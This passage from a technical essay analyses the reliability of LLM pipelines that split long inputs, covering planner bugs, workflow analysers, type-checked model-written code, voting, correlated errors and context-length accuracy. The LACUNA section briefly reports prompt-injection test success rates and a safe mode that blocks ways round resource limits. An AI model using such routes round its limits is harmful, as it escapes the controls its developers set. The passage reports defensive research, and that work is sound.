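In this rule, c_in is the price of one input token and c⊕ is the cost of merging one answer. A text four times as long gets about twice as many pieces per split. But merging is free in the trace, so c⊕ is zero and the rule divides by zero. The planner then raises k until an accuracy estimate meets a target or until k is at least the length of the text divided by the context window. The text in the trace is about 4.1 windows long, so this second step may have produced the trace's k = 5. A sample plan on the λ-RLM project page has k = 8. Roy and colleagues, discussing an experiment with random values of k, give k = 2 as an example of a bad choice because it makes too few pieces.

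The second check, on rounding, shows that the planner's own formula produces the same mismatch between the trace's threshold and its six calls, so a rounded figure in print may not be the only cause. The formula sets τ to n/k, rounded down, unless the context window is smaller. If "131K" means 131,072 tokens, a fifth of the text is 26,214.4 tokens, so τ is 26,214. The termination proof rounds the length of each piece up to 26,215, which is one token over τ. `solve` therefore splits all five pieces again, and the run makes 26 calls instead of 6.

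The cost estimate would not reveal the problem, because the planner calculates the number of levels from the context window instead of τ and still predicts one split. The run could also make 14 calls instead of 26, because only two of the five pieces are too long if SPLIT divides the tokens as evenly as possible. Rounding the threshold up would fix all of this. But a developer who tested the code only on texts of exactly 100,000 tokens would never see the bug, because 100,000 is divisible by five.

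The third check concerns the filter in the search plan, which decides whether to keep each piece by looking at a preview only a tenth of τ long. Roy and colleagues don't define "relevant", so suppose the filter looks for a keyword from the question. In the million-token example, τ is 27,000 and the first split makes pieces of 200,000 tokens, so each preview has 2,700 tokens, or 1.35% of its piece. If the keyword appears only once in the text, at a random position, the first filter keeps the right piece about 1.35% of the time. Otherwise it discards that piece and the evidence in it.

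This filter is deterministic and always returns a result, so it meets both of Roy and colleagues' assumptions. But it drops the same evidence on every run, and even a perfect model could not make up for the loss, because no leaf call receives the passage containing that evidence.

### Bugs in fixed workflows

Mistakes in fixed control code are common outside research prototypes too. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 popular frameworks for building agent workflows. Excluding reports about configuration, the software environment and the quality of the model's answers left 783 bugs in the workflows themselves. About a quarter of these are visible in a diagram of the steps and their connections. The rest depend on how the steps behave, for example what happens when two steps write to the same variable.

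One workflow had research, analysis and verification steps. The verification step always sent the work back to the analysis step, and the fixed code had no way out of this loop, so the model had no part in the decision to continue. The run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, though it should have cost less than $50. Each step looked fine by itself, and the framework accepted the program without an error.

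Chen and colleagues built APSIS, an analyser that looks for such bugs before a workflow runs. It translates workflows from different frameworks into a common graph. The graph also records facts about behaviour, such as whether a step needs a certain input and how the program combines two values written at the same time. APSIS then searches the graph for 12 patterns, such as a loop with no exit. This takes less than a second for a typical workflow.

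APSIS was tested on 135 buggy workflows and the maintainers' fixed versions of them. A perfect tool would flag every buggy version and none of the fixed ones.

| Tool | Buggy versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
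| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the patterns that use facts about behaviour, APSIS found only 50% of the bugs.

The 84% is probably somewhat inflated. The collection includes only bugs that leave a trace in the workflow's graph, and Chen and colleagues based the bug categories on 31 reports from the same collection. Their search for new bugs is better evidence. They ran APSIS on workflows from more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 unknown bugs in 21 code repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other 3. None of this measures what share of all workflows have bugs.

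Many of these frameworks let a model choose the next step, so their workflows need not follow the leaf principle. But one of the new bugs was in an example program that NVIDIA ships with its agent toolkit, and that program is much like λ-RLM. It splits a batch, has parallel steps summarise the parts, and collects the summaries in a shared list. The list had no rule for combining simultaneous writes, so if two steps finished in the same round, one summary could overwrite the other, or the program could stop with an error. The bug appeared only with batches large enough for parallel writes, so a small test would have passed. Another project had a limit on the number of loop rounds, but the program could never reach the line that enforced it.

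### Type-checking code that a model wrote

Developers can also let the model write the control code during the run. Some of the code outside the leaves then doesn't exist before the run, but a compiler still checks what the model writes before that code executes.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in the programming language Scala. A developer writes a call such as `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, where `Int` means the result must be a whole number. When the program reaches this line, the model writes Scala code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

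The compiler guarantees several things about any code that passes:

- It uses only variables and functions that are available at that point in the program.
- Its result has the right type, and so does every value it passes to a function.
- Nothing runs unless the whole piece of code passes. In one example, the model's code first subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects all of it, and the balance stays at 100.
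- With an extra compiler feature, the code can use only the resources the developer has granted it, such as a particular file or network connection. A separate safe mode has to block two ways around this, one of which is starting an outside program.

On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code one model wrote. It rejected 22.4% of the same model's code on customer-service tasks for a shop, and 89% of a weaker model's code on telecom tasks. These rejections protect the system, but the agent makes no progress until some code passes. Across all the customer-service tasks, the stronger model solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

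The compiler in effect proves that each piece of code meets a specification, but that specification is only a type. Code that subtracts 5 instead of 50 still returns a whole number, so it passes the check and runs. As Zhao and colleagues put it, "Well-typed is not correct." Resource limits have a similar gap, because the model can still misuse a resource that the task needs. In prompt injection tests, the attacker succeeded in 7 of 949 attempts against one model and 1 of 949 against another.

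*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a similar approach. The type checker covers the developer's code and the model's code together, so the same rules on file access, data origin and the flow of private information apply to both. The model may still write any computation without side effects, and it may start further agents under the same or stricter rules.

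Type checking in LACUNA does not guarantee that a run will end. The model's code may contain another `agent` call, the code for that call may contain one too, and the types do not limit the depth of these nested calls. Zhao and colleagues therefore let developers set a maximum depth, although a low maximum can also cut off a long task that was going well.

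## How errors at the leaves add up

Even if the fixed code in a pipeline is correct, the leaves can return wrong answers. The damage depends on how often they are wrong, whether they tend to be wrong together, and what the composition operator does with their answers. The error rate e is the probability that one model call answers its sub-question wrongly, so a leaf accuracy of 99% is an error rate of 1%.

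### The arithmetic of bounded failure

For a pipeline with m leaves, there are two basic formulas:

```
P(at least one leaf is wrong) ≤ m · e
P(all leaves are right) = (1 − e)^m     if errors are independent
```

The first formula is called the union bound, and it holds however the errors are related. Adding up the m error probabilities counts a run with three wrong leaves three times, so the sum can be too high but never too low. The second formula requires the errors to be independent, which means that an error at one leaf doesn't change the probability of an error at another.

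With 125 leaves and an error rate of 0.1%, the union bound puts the chance of any error at 12.5% or less, and the second formula gives 11.8%. With 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, m · e is 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The second formula gives a chance of about 4 in 100,000 that all the leaves are right.

Failure is bounded in this sense, but the bound is useful only if e is much smaller than 1/m. To guarantee 95% success on 1,000 leaves without assuming independence, each leaf's error rate must be at most one in 20,000.

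Errors that cluster by run make a fully correct run more likely than independent errors do. If all the errors fell in the same few runs, perhaps because the model service malfunctioned for an hour, only 1% of runs would fail. The usual repair doesn't work, however, when errors cluster on particular inputs.

### What the composition operator does with an error

With 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, ten leaves are wrong on average, whether or not the errors are independent. The effect of those ten errors depends on the operator that combines the leaf outputs.

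Suppose each leaf translates one function of a program, and the program works only if every function is right. Then about 4 runs in 100,000 succeed.

If each leaf instead decides whether one of the 1,000 letters is a complaint, and the code counts the complaints, ten wrong decisions change the total by at most ten, or 1% of the letters. The change is smaller if some errors cancel out, but it can still be a large share of a small count. If only 20 of the letters are complaints, the leaves wrongly label about ten other letters as complaints and miss almost no real ones, so the pipeline reports about 30.

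An "any positive" operator returns yes if at least one leaf does. Suppose a pipeline uses it to check whether any of 1,000 contracts contains a certain clause. If none does, and each leaf independently has a 1% chance of a false positive, the pipeline wrongly returns yes in 99.996% of runs. If the model instead errs only by missing the clause, also 1% of the time, and one contract contains it, the pipeline misses it in 1% of runs. A developer who knows that the model errs toward false positives can send each positive to a second, stricter check, which adds about ten calls.

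Comparisons tolerate errors up to a margin. In the printed λ-RLM trace, the totals were 200 descriptions and 240 numeric values. If those totals were correct, the model would have to mislabel 20 numeric questions as descriptions, with no errors the other way, to produce a tie. Forming pairs multiplies errors. In the earlier example with 131 qualifying users, missing one user removes 130 pairs.

### λ-RLM's accuracy theorem

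Roy and colleagues have a theorem on how accuracy changes with the length of the text. Write A for the leaf accuracy at the threshold length τ, and A⊕ for the probability that a merge preserves the correct answer when its inputs are correct. As before, the program splits a text of n tokens into k pieces at each of d levels. The proof requires all k^d leaves and all d levels of merging to be right:

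```
accuracy ≥ A^(k^d) · A⊕^d ≥ A^(nk/τ) · A⊕^d
```

The second step uses the fact that k^d is at most nk/τ. Since nk/τ is proportional to the length of the text, the accuracy bound falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Multiplying the leaf accuracies requires independent errors, which is stated in the proof sketch but not in the list of assumptions.

The sketch then rewrites the bound as

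```
(n/τ)^(log_k A) · A⊕^d
```

and concludes that accuracy falls only as a power of n, which is much slower. A corollary repeats this as a scaling law and contrasts it with the exponential decay of a direct model call. But the first factor equals A raised to the power log_k(n/τ), and apart from rounding that is A^d. The exponent has changed from the number of leaves to the number of levels.

The difference is large. With a leaf accuracy of 0.95, k = 5 and d = 3, there are 125 leaves:

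```
A^(k^d) = 0.95^125 = 0.0016
A^d     = 0.95^3   = 0.857
```

If leaf errors are independent, the probability that all leaves are right is 0.0016, so the power law is false for tasks that need every leaf to be right.

The comparison with a direct call also fails for them. Roy and colleagues model context rot with the formula A₀ · ρ^(n/K), where A₀ is the highest accuracy the model reaches, ρ is a decay factor of at most 1, and K is the context window. If code cuts the text into L equal leaves, each has n/L tokens and an accuracy of A₀ · ρ^(n/(LK)). Multiplying L of these gives

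```
all L leaves right:  A₀^L · ρ^(n/K)
one direct call:     A₀ · ρ^(n/K)
```

The context-rot factor is the same in both lines, and splitting only adds more factors of A₀, so under this formula splitting never makes a fully correct result more likely when every leaf has to be right. Splitting can still help when the text doesn't fit into one call, when real accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts, or when the answer can be correct despite a few wrong leaves.

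The planner relies on the optimistic exponent too. It raises k until A^d · A⊕^d reaches a target, which was 80% in the experiments. For a million-token text with a window of 27,000 tokens, a leaf accuracy of 95% and perfect merging, k = 2 requires six levels. Since 0.95^6 is only 74%, the planner tries k = 3, which requires four levels and meets the target because 0.95^4 is 81%. But the number of leaves rises from 64 to 81, so at the same leaf accuracy, the chance that all of them are right falls from 3.8% to 1.6%.

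The theorem also counts one merge per level, or three for k = 5 and d = 3, although the cost bound counts all 31 merges in that tree. If each merge preserves a correct answer 99% of the time, the chance that every merge does so is 97% for three merges and 73% for 31.

One part of the theorem does hold. If each query depends on a single leaf and the merging is perfect, the accuracy per query equals the leaf accuracy, however long the text is. Labelling 1,000 separate questions is such a task, as long as each label is judged by itself. The corollary omits "per query", which makes it wrong, because a list of 1,000 labels that are each right 95% of the time almost certainly contains errors. Searching for a single fact that only one piece contains also seems to qualify, provided that the leaves reading the other pieces don't return a false match that the operator selects over the correct one.

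### Voting on every step

Developers can lower the error rate by asking a model the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea furthest with MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi as their test. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that a model writing out the whole solution usually succeeds with up to five or six disks and almost always fails with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves, and counted a single wrong move as failure.

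In MAKER, each model call makes one move. The model receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the new position, which code passes to the next step. The calls form a long chain instead of a tree, but each one is still a small leaf, called from a loop that people wrote.

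For each step, the code collects answers until one answer has k more votes than any other. (Here k is the required lead, not the number of pieces.) Suppose a call is right with probability p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because the wrong votes never split. Now take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is lower by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image,

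```
P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

If p is above one half, a larger lead makes this probability as high as one likes. With p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead k | Error rate per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
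| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of 3 takes about 3.06 votes per step on average, and a lead of 4 takes about 4.08. Raising the lead from 3 to 4 therefore adds roughly a million calls and increases the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

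Voting works only if the steps are tiny. A call that makes 1,000 moves, each right 99% of the time, gets them all right about 4 times in 100,000. Collecting a few correct votes would take tens of thousands of calls. λ-RLM's leaves have a milder form of this problem. If a leaf in the trace labels each of its 200 or so questions correctly 99% of the time, its whole list is right only 13% of the time. Voting would work better with one question per call, but that takes 200 times as many calls, even before repeating any of them for a vote.

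For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made about one error per 1,000 steps, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error, and nearly every step was decided after the first three votes.

This was one run on one puzzle, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle without a model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were testing whether models can carry out a known plan, not find one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory in which local cross-checks keep errors near zero even in very deep systems. It says the match is only structural, because the theory concerns checks that never approve a wrong answer, and a vote can approve one.

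### Leaves that are wrong every time

The voting formula assumes that each call on a leaf has the same chance of being right, whatever earlier calls returned. An average leaf accuracy of 99% does not guarantee this, because the model may be right 99% of the time on every leaf, or always right on 99% of the leaves and always wrong on the rest. Voting removes nearly all errors in the first case but none in the second.

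Suppose each leaf has a 0.1% chance of being one the model always gets wrong, and voting gives the right answer on all the others. A run with 1,000 leaves then succeeds with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, however many votes the code collects. With a million leaves, even a one-in-a-million chance per leaf would cause about two in three runs to fail.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result as a theorem. Let S be everything the votes on a question share, such as the model, the prompt and the text, and let p(S) be the accuracy of a single vote given S. As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Voting lowers accuracy when p(S) is below one half. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by 3 picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

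Asking every leaf twice is a simple way to tell whether errors are independent or fall on the same leaves each time. At a 1% error rate, both answers are wrong for about 1 leaf in 10,000 if errors are independent, and for 100 in 10,000 if the model always fails on the same leaves. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times. That is encouraging, but the true share could still be about 0.03%, or some 300 steps in the full puzzle. The full run is much stronger evidence that such repeated errors are rare.

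Some of the errors were not independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Both were wrong on many more when the code accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model went wrong early and kept repeating itself. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of the cases where both votes were wrong.

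Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and put disk 13 on that peg. Both answers made the same illegal move but gave different new positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the wrong votes. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than others. They write that even one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

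### How often calls to one model fail together

The Hanoi steps were easy for the model. On harder questions, repeated calls share far more of their errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 150 questions from each of three models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no way of choosing among the answers could have produced the correct one.

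Voting can lower accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5. The runs often shared a misreading, such as counting a person twice because they appeared in two shots.

A common formula converts n correlated votes into a number of independent ones:

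```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)
```

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes, not the decay factor from λ-RLM. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a correlation of 0.3 reduces eight attempts to 2.6 effective votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula describes how close the share of correct votes stays to its average, but not whether that average is above one half, so it can't replace the theorem in *Odds Law*.

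Changing the prompt between calls might make the errors less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording it or adding noise. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving each call a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It reports that this did not work, because the model's accuracy mattered much more.

### Votes among different models

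Different models share many errors, so using several models instead of one does not guarantee independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

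Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two models that judge the same true-or-false claims. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

```
P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same input 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%. Lowering the correlation helps, but even at zero correlation the product of the two error rates, p₁p₂, remains, and a more different model may also be less accurate.

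The measurements cover 15 open models and five datasets, and compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They use probes, which are small classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

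Even with a large pool of models, a vote cannot select an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy is at most one minus the rate at which all models fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was too low, at about 2%. All the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

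These figures come from hard benchmark questions, so they do not transfer directly to a leaf that sorts a letter or moves a disk. But they show that adding models does not remove the need to measure how often all the votes on a leaf are wrong at once.

That measurement normally needs correct answers to compare with. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody has to look up which claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

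### Passing uncertainty up the tree

Some leaf outputs are less certain than others, and a pipeline can use this information. If a single move takes eighteen votes to decide, that is a warning, even if the right answer eventually wins. λ-RLM cannot use such warnings because MERGECOUNTS adds uncertain counts the same way as reliable ones.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how programs pass on signals of uncertainty, such as probabilities, scores from a judging model, or disagreement between samples. It describes two approaches for merging branches of a workflow. Some systems combine the scores of all branches into one score for the result, while others use the scores to choose one branch and drop the rest.

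Xia and colleagues argue that the most serious failures often concern what a number means rather than whether it is accurate. A later step may treat a score for one step as a judgement about the whole result. Suppose 125 leaves each return a count with 95% confidence, and the code averages these confidence figures and prints "95% confident" beside the total. Each figure may be correct for its own leaf, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 125 counts are right is 0.16%.

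With a fixed operator, a developer can choose the right formula in advance. Let qᵢ be the probability that leaf i assigns to "yes" in a counting or any-positive task, and cᵢ its confidence that its own answer is right:

```
expected number of positives   = q₁ + q₂ + ... + qₘ
P(at least one true positive)  ≤ q₁ + q₂ + ... + qₘ
P(all answers right)           ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + ... + (1 − cₘ)]
```

These lines all need calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but none of them needs independent errors. According to Xia and colleagues, many studies have found language models to be overconfident. They also list as an open problem how to tell when a signal stays calibrated after a program combines it with others or it passes from one model to another. Existing guarantees cover only systems in which every part uses the same kind of signal.

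Small calibration errors matter a great deal when there are many leaves. If 1,000 leaves each report 99.99% confidence, the last formula implies that all of them are right in at least 90% of runs. If their true accuracy is 99% and the errors are independent, all of them are right in only 0.004% of runs.

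## What is lost when the input is split

A pipeline can return a wrong result even if every leaf answers its sub-question correctly, because the final answer may depend on passages in different pieces of the input. Developers accept this risk because models read short texts more accurately than long ones.

### How accuracy falls with length

The accuracy of 2024 models fell steeply as inputs grew longer. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models a long list of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Llama 3.1 70B was right every time on lists of up to 32,000 tokens, but only 15% of the time at 128,000. GPT-4o made no mistakes on this task at any length, but its accuracy at finding, for example, the third smallest number in a list fell from 67% at 1,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000.

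Newer models have nearly solved lookups, but not the harder kind of task. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models found facts stated in the text almost equally well at all lengths. They did much worse with length at state tracking, which means working out where a long series of changes leads, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps. They also got worse at pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games, although more games should make that easier. On such tasks, scores dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were often no better at the cup game than random guessing. (Yen and colleagues had told them not to solve it with code.)

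Accuracy declines less on ordinary questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one were less accurate at the longer length, and the exception was right less than 30% of the time at both. MiniMax M2, one of the best, fell from 95% to 89%. Most of the models also made up answers more often when the text was longer.

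Task difficulty also affects how well models handle long inputs. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some tasks of 128,000 tokens and far worse on harder versions of them. Roy and colleagues' formula for context rot has a single decay factor, but these results suggest that the factor depends on the task as well as the model.

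Restricting a model's output to a fixed set of choices does not prevent accuracy from falling on longer inputs either. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of one such model, Jev, fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev did worst when the evidence was in the middle of the text. The λ-RLM trace used a leaf threshold of 26,000 tokens because that fitted into the context window. A developer who wants accurate leaves should instead measure the model's accuracy on the leaf's question at several input lengths, and may end up with a much lower threshold.

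### When splitting is harmless

Functional programming has an exact condition for this. Gibbons (1996), in *The Third Homomorphism Theorem*, building on Richard Bird's work from the 1980s, defines a list homomorphism as a function whose answer for two joined lists follows from its answers for each:

```
answer(x + y) = merge(answer(x), answer(y))
```

Here x + y means x followed by y, and the same merge function must work for all x and y. The functions that meet this condition, called list homomorphisms, are exactly those that a map followed by a reduce can compute wherever the input is split.

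Gibbons also proves a test that doesn't require knowing the merge function. If replacing each of the two lists with another that has the same answer can change the answer for the joined list, the function is not a list homomorphism, because the merge would have to return different outputs for the same inputs.

Counting passes. The number of complaints in two stacks of letters is the sum of the numbers in each.

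The code can't compute the mean of the whole input from the leaves' means alone. For example, the lists [2, 4] and [3] both have a mean of 3, but adding a 9 to each gives means of 5 and 6. If each leaf returns a sum and a count instead, the code can add up the sums and the counts, then divide the total sum by the total count.

The second smallest number in a list also can't be computed from the second smallest number in each part. It is 5 in both [1, 5, 9] and [4, 5, 6], but after joining [2, 3] to each list it is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. If each leaf returns its two smallest numbers, the code can find the right answer among them. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a planner model made this change itself when given a question about the second smallest number, writing a prompt that asked each leaf for the two smallest.

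The median cannot be computed from leaf answers of any fixed size. Suppose a leaf receives the numbers 3, 8 and 20, and the other piece contains two numbers. If those are 1 and 2, the median of all five is 3. If they are 1 and 100, it is 8, and if they are 100 and 200, it is 20. Any of the leaf's numbers could be the median, so the leaf has to return all of them, and its answer grows with the size of its piece. Code can easily sort a long list, but the model has to copy every number correctly.

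If an approximate median is good enough, a leaf's summary does not have to grow with its piece of the input. *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (2016) discusses summaries of parts of a data stream that programs can merge without losing accuracy. The size of these summaries depends on the error the user will tolerate.

The median also shows that splitting is useful only when the leaf answers are short as well as sufficient. A leaf that returns its whole piece unchanged always passes the test, because it discards nothing, but the merge then has to answer the question from the full text. If a model does the merging, its input is as long as the original.

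Finding such an answer can take some thought. In the cup game, a leaf that receives the middle of the game cannot determine where the ball is, because its input leaves out the earlier swaps. It can still report where the contents of each cup end up, for example that whatever was under cup 1 is now under cup 4. With five cups, each leaf returns a list of five numbers, and the code can follow the ball through these lists in order. A task can therefore be easy to split even if models fail badly on it at full length.

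Hiding the rest of the input can even help when a sub-question depends only on its own piece. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to solve each subtask in a separate context with models that read the full record of earlier work. With enough training data, both did well on problems like those in training. On records only modestly longer than the training examples, the models that read the full record failed, while those using separate contexts stayed accurate. The full record lets a model learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training.

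### A definition on page 2 and a clause on page 90

Suppose page 90 of a contract allows the supplier to share customer data with its "Affiliates", and page 2 defines Affiliates as group companies within the same country. A customer asks whether the supplier may send data to a foreign subsidiary. Based only on the text each received, the leaf given page 90 correctly reports that sharing with Affiliates is allowed, and the leaf given page 2 correctly reports that its piece contains no rule on sharing data.

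In a second contract, the definition includes foreign companies. The two leaves return the same reports as before, but the correct answer changes from no to yes. Because the merge is deterministic and receives identical inputs for both contracts, its output cannot be right for both. A perfect leaf model would not help, because both leaf reports are already correct.

*SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two problems of this kind, which were identified in earlier work on a system called LLM×MapReduce. One is dependency between pieces, as in this contract. The other is conflict between pieces, as when an amendment on page 120 changes a price on page 10.

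Overlapping the pieces is a common remedy, but it helps only near the cuts. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which splits legal documents into parts of uniform size, adds an extra piece at every cut that joins the end of one part to the start of the next. This preserves a clause that the cut would have split, but page 2 and page 90 still never appear in the same piece. In a counting task, overlap can also make two leaves count the same item. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B and found no consistent gain. On one set of questions, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

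### Three factors in the final score

Xu and colleagues split the loss of a divide-and-merge system into three factors. Ideal leaf answers are the best ones possible in the format that the leaves must use. Each line below divides one score by another:

```
task fidelity       = best merge of ideal leaf answers
                      / perfect answer
aggregator fidelity = actual merge of ideal leaf answers
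                      / best merge of ideal leaf answers
model fidelity      = actual merge of actual leaf answers
                      / actual merge of ideal leaf answers

retained score = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity
```

The product equals the pipeline's score by definition because the intermediate scores cancel. If 20 out of 100 contract questions depend on a definition in another piece, and the pipeline cannot answer them correctly, task fidelity is 0.8. If the actual merge keeps 95% of that score and the actual leaves keep 90% of the result, the pipeline scores 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. A perfect model and a perfect merge would raise the score only to 0.8.

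Task fidelity depends on both the question and what the leaves return. When the task is to compute a mean, fidelity is low if the leaves return only means, and 1 if they return sums and counts.

The framework has three regimes. In the first, all the losses are negligible, as when a capable model looks up a single fact. In the second, task loss dominates because the pieces depend on each other. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect", and a better model doesn't help much with it. In the third, which they call "brain fog", the loss from long inputs dominates, and splitting helps most.

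Nobody can observe ideal leaf answers for most real tasks, so the factors are hard to measure separately. The experiments rely on indirect evidence, such as how the score changes with the size of the pieces.

### When pieces beat one long call

Xu and colleagues also have a proposition about very long texts. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the retained score, which turns the product of three factors into a sum. The proposition compares one call to a strong model with a split system, possibly built from weaker models, on a text of length T. It has two premises:

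- The strong model's loss grows faster than the text, so that loss divided by T eventually exceeds any number.
- The pieces have a fixed size, and each adds at most a constant amount to the split system's loss, including the cost of splitting and merging.

The number of pieces is proportional to T, so the split system's loss grows at most in proportion to T. The strong model's loss must eventually exceed it, and beyond that length the split system scores higher.

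The argument depends mostly on the premise about the strong model, which Roy and colleagues' own formula for context rot does not satisfy. The formula multiplies accuracy by the same factor for every added stretch of text, so the logarithmic loss grows only linearly. The measurements are mixed. On the key lookup, GPT-4o mini's loss rose from 0.15 to 0.51, much more than double, when the list grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the number task, GPT-4o's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11, less than double.

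The proposition also doesn't guarantee a good score. When the loss grows linearly, the score falls exponentially, so both methods may be useless by the time the split system scores higher. The premise about the pieces assumes that dependencies between them add only a limited loss, which is in doubt for a contract.

### Results by task and model

The experiments covered six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. One model answered for each piece, then merged the answers in another call. The table compares a single call on the whole text with the best result from seven piece sizes between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens.

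| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, pieces | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value of a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the Kth smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a text | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
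| Name a masked speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

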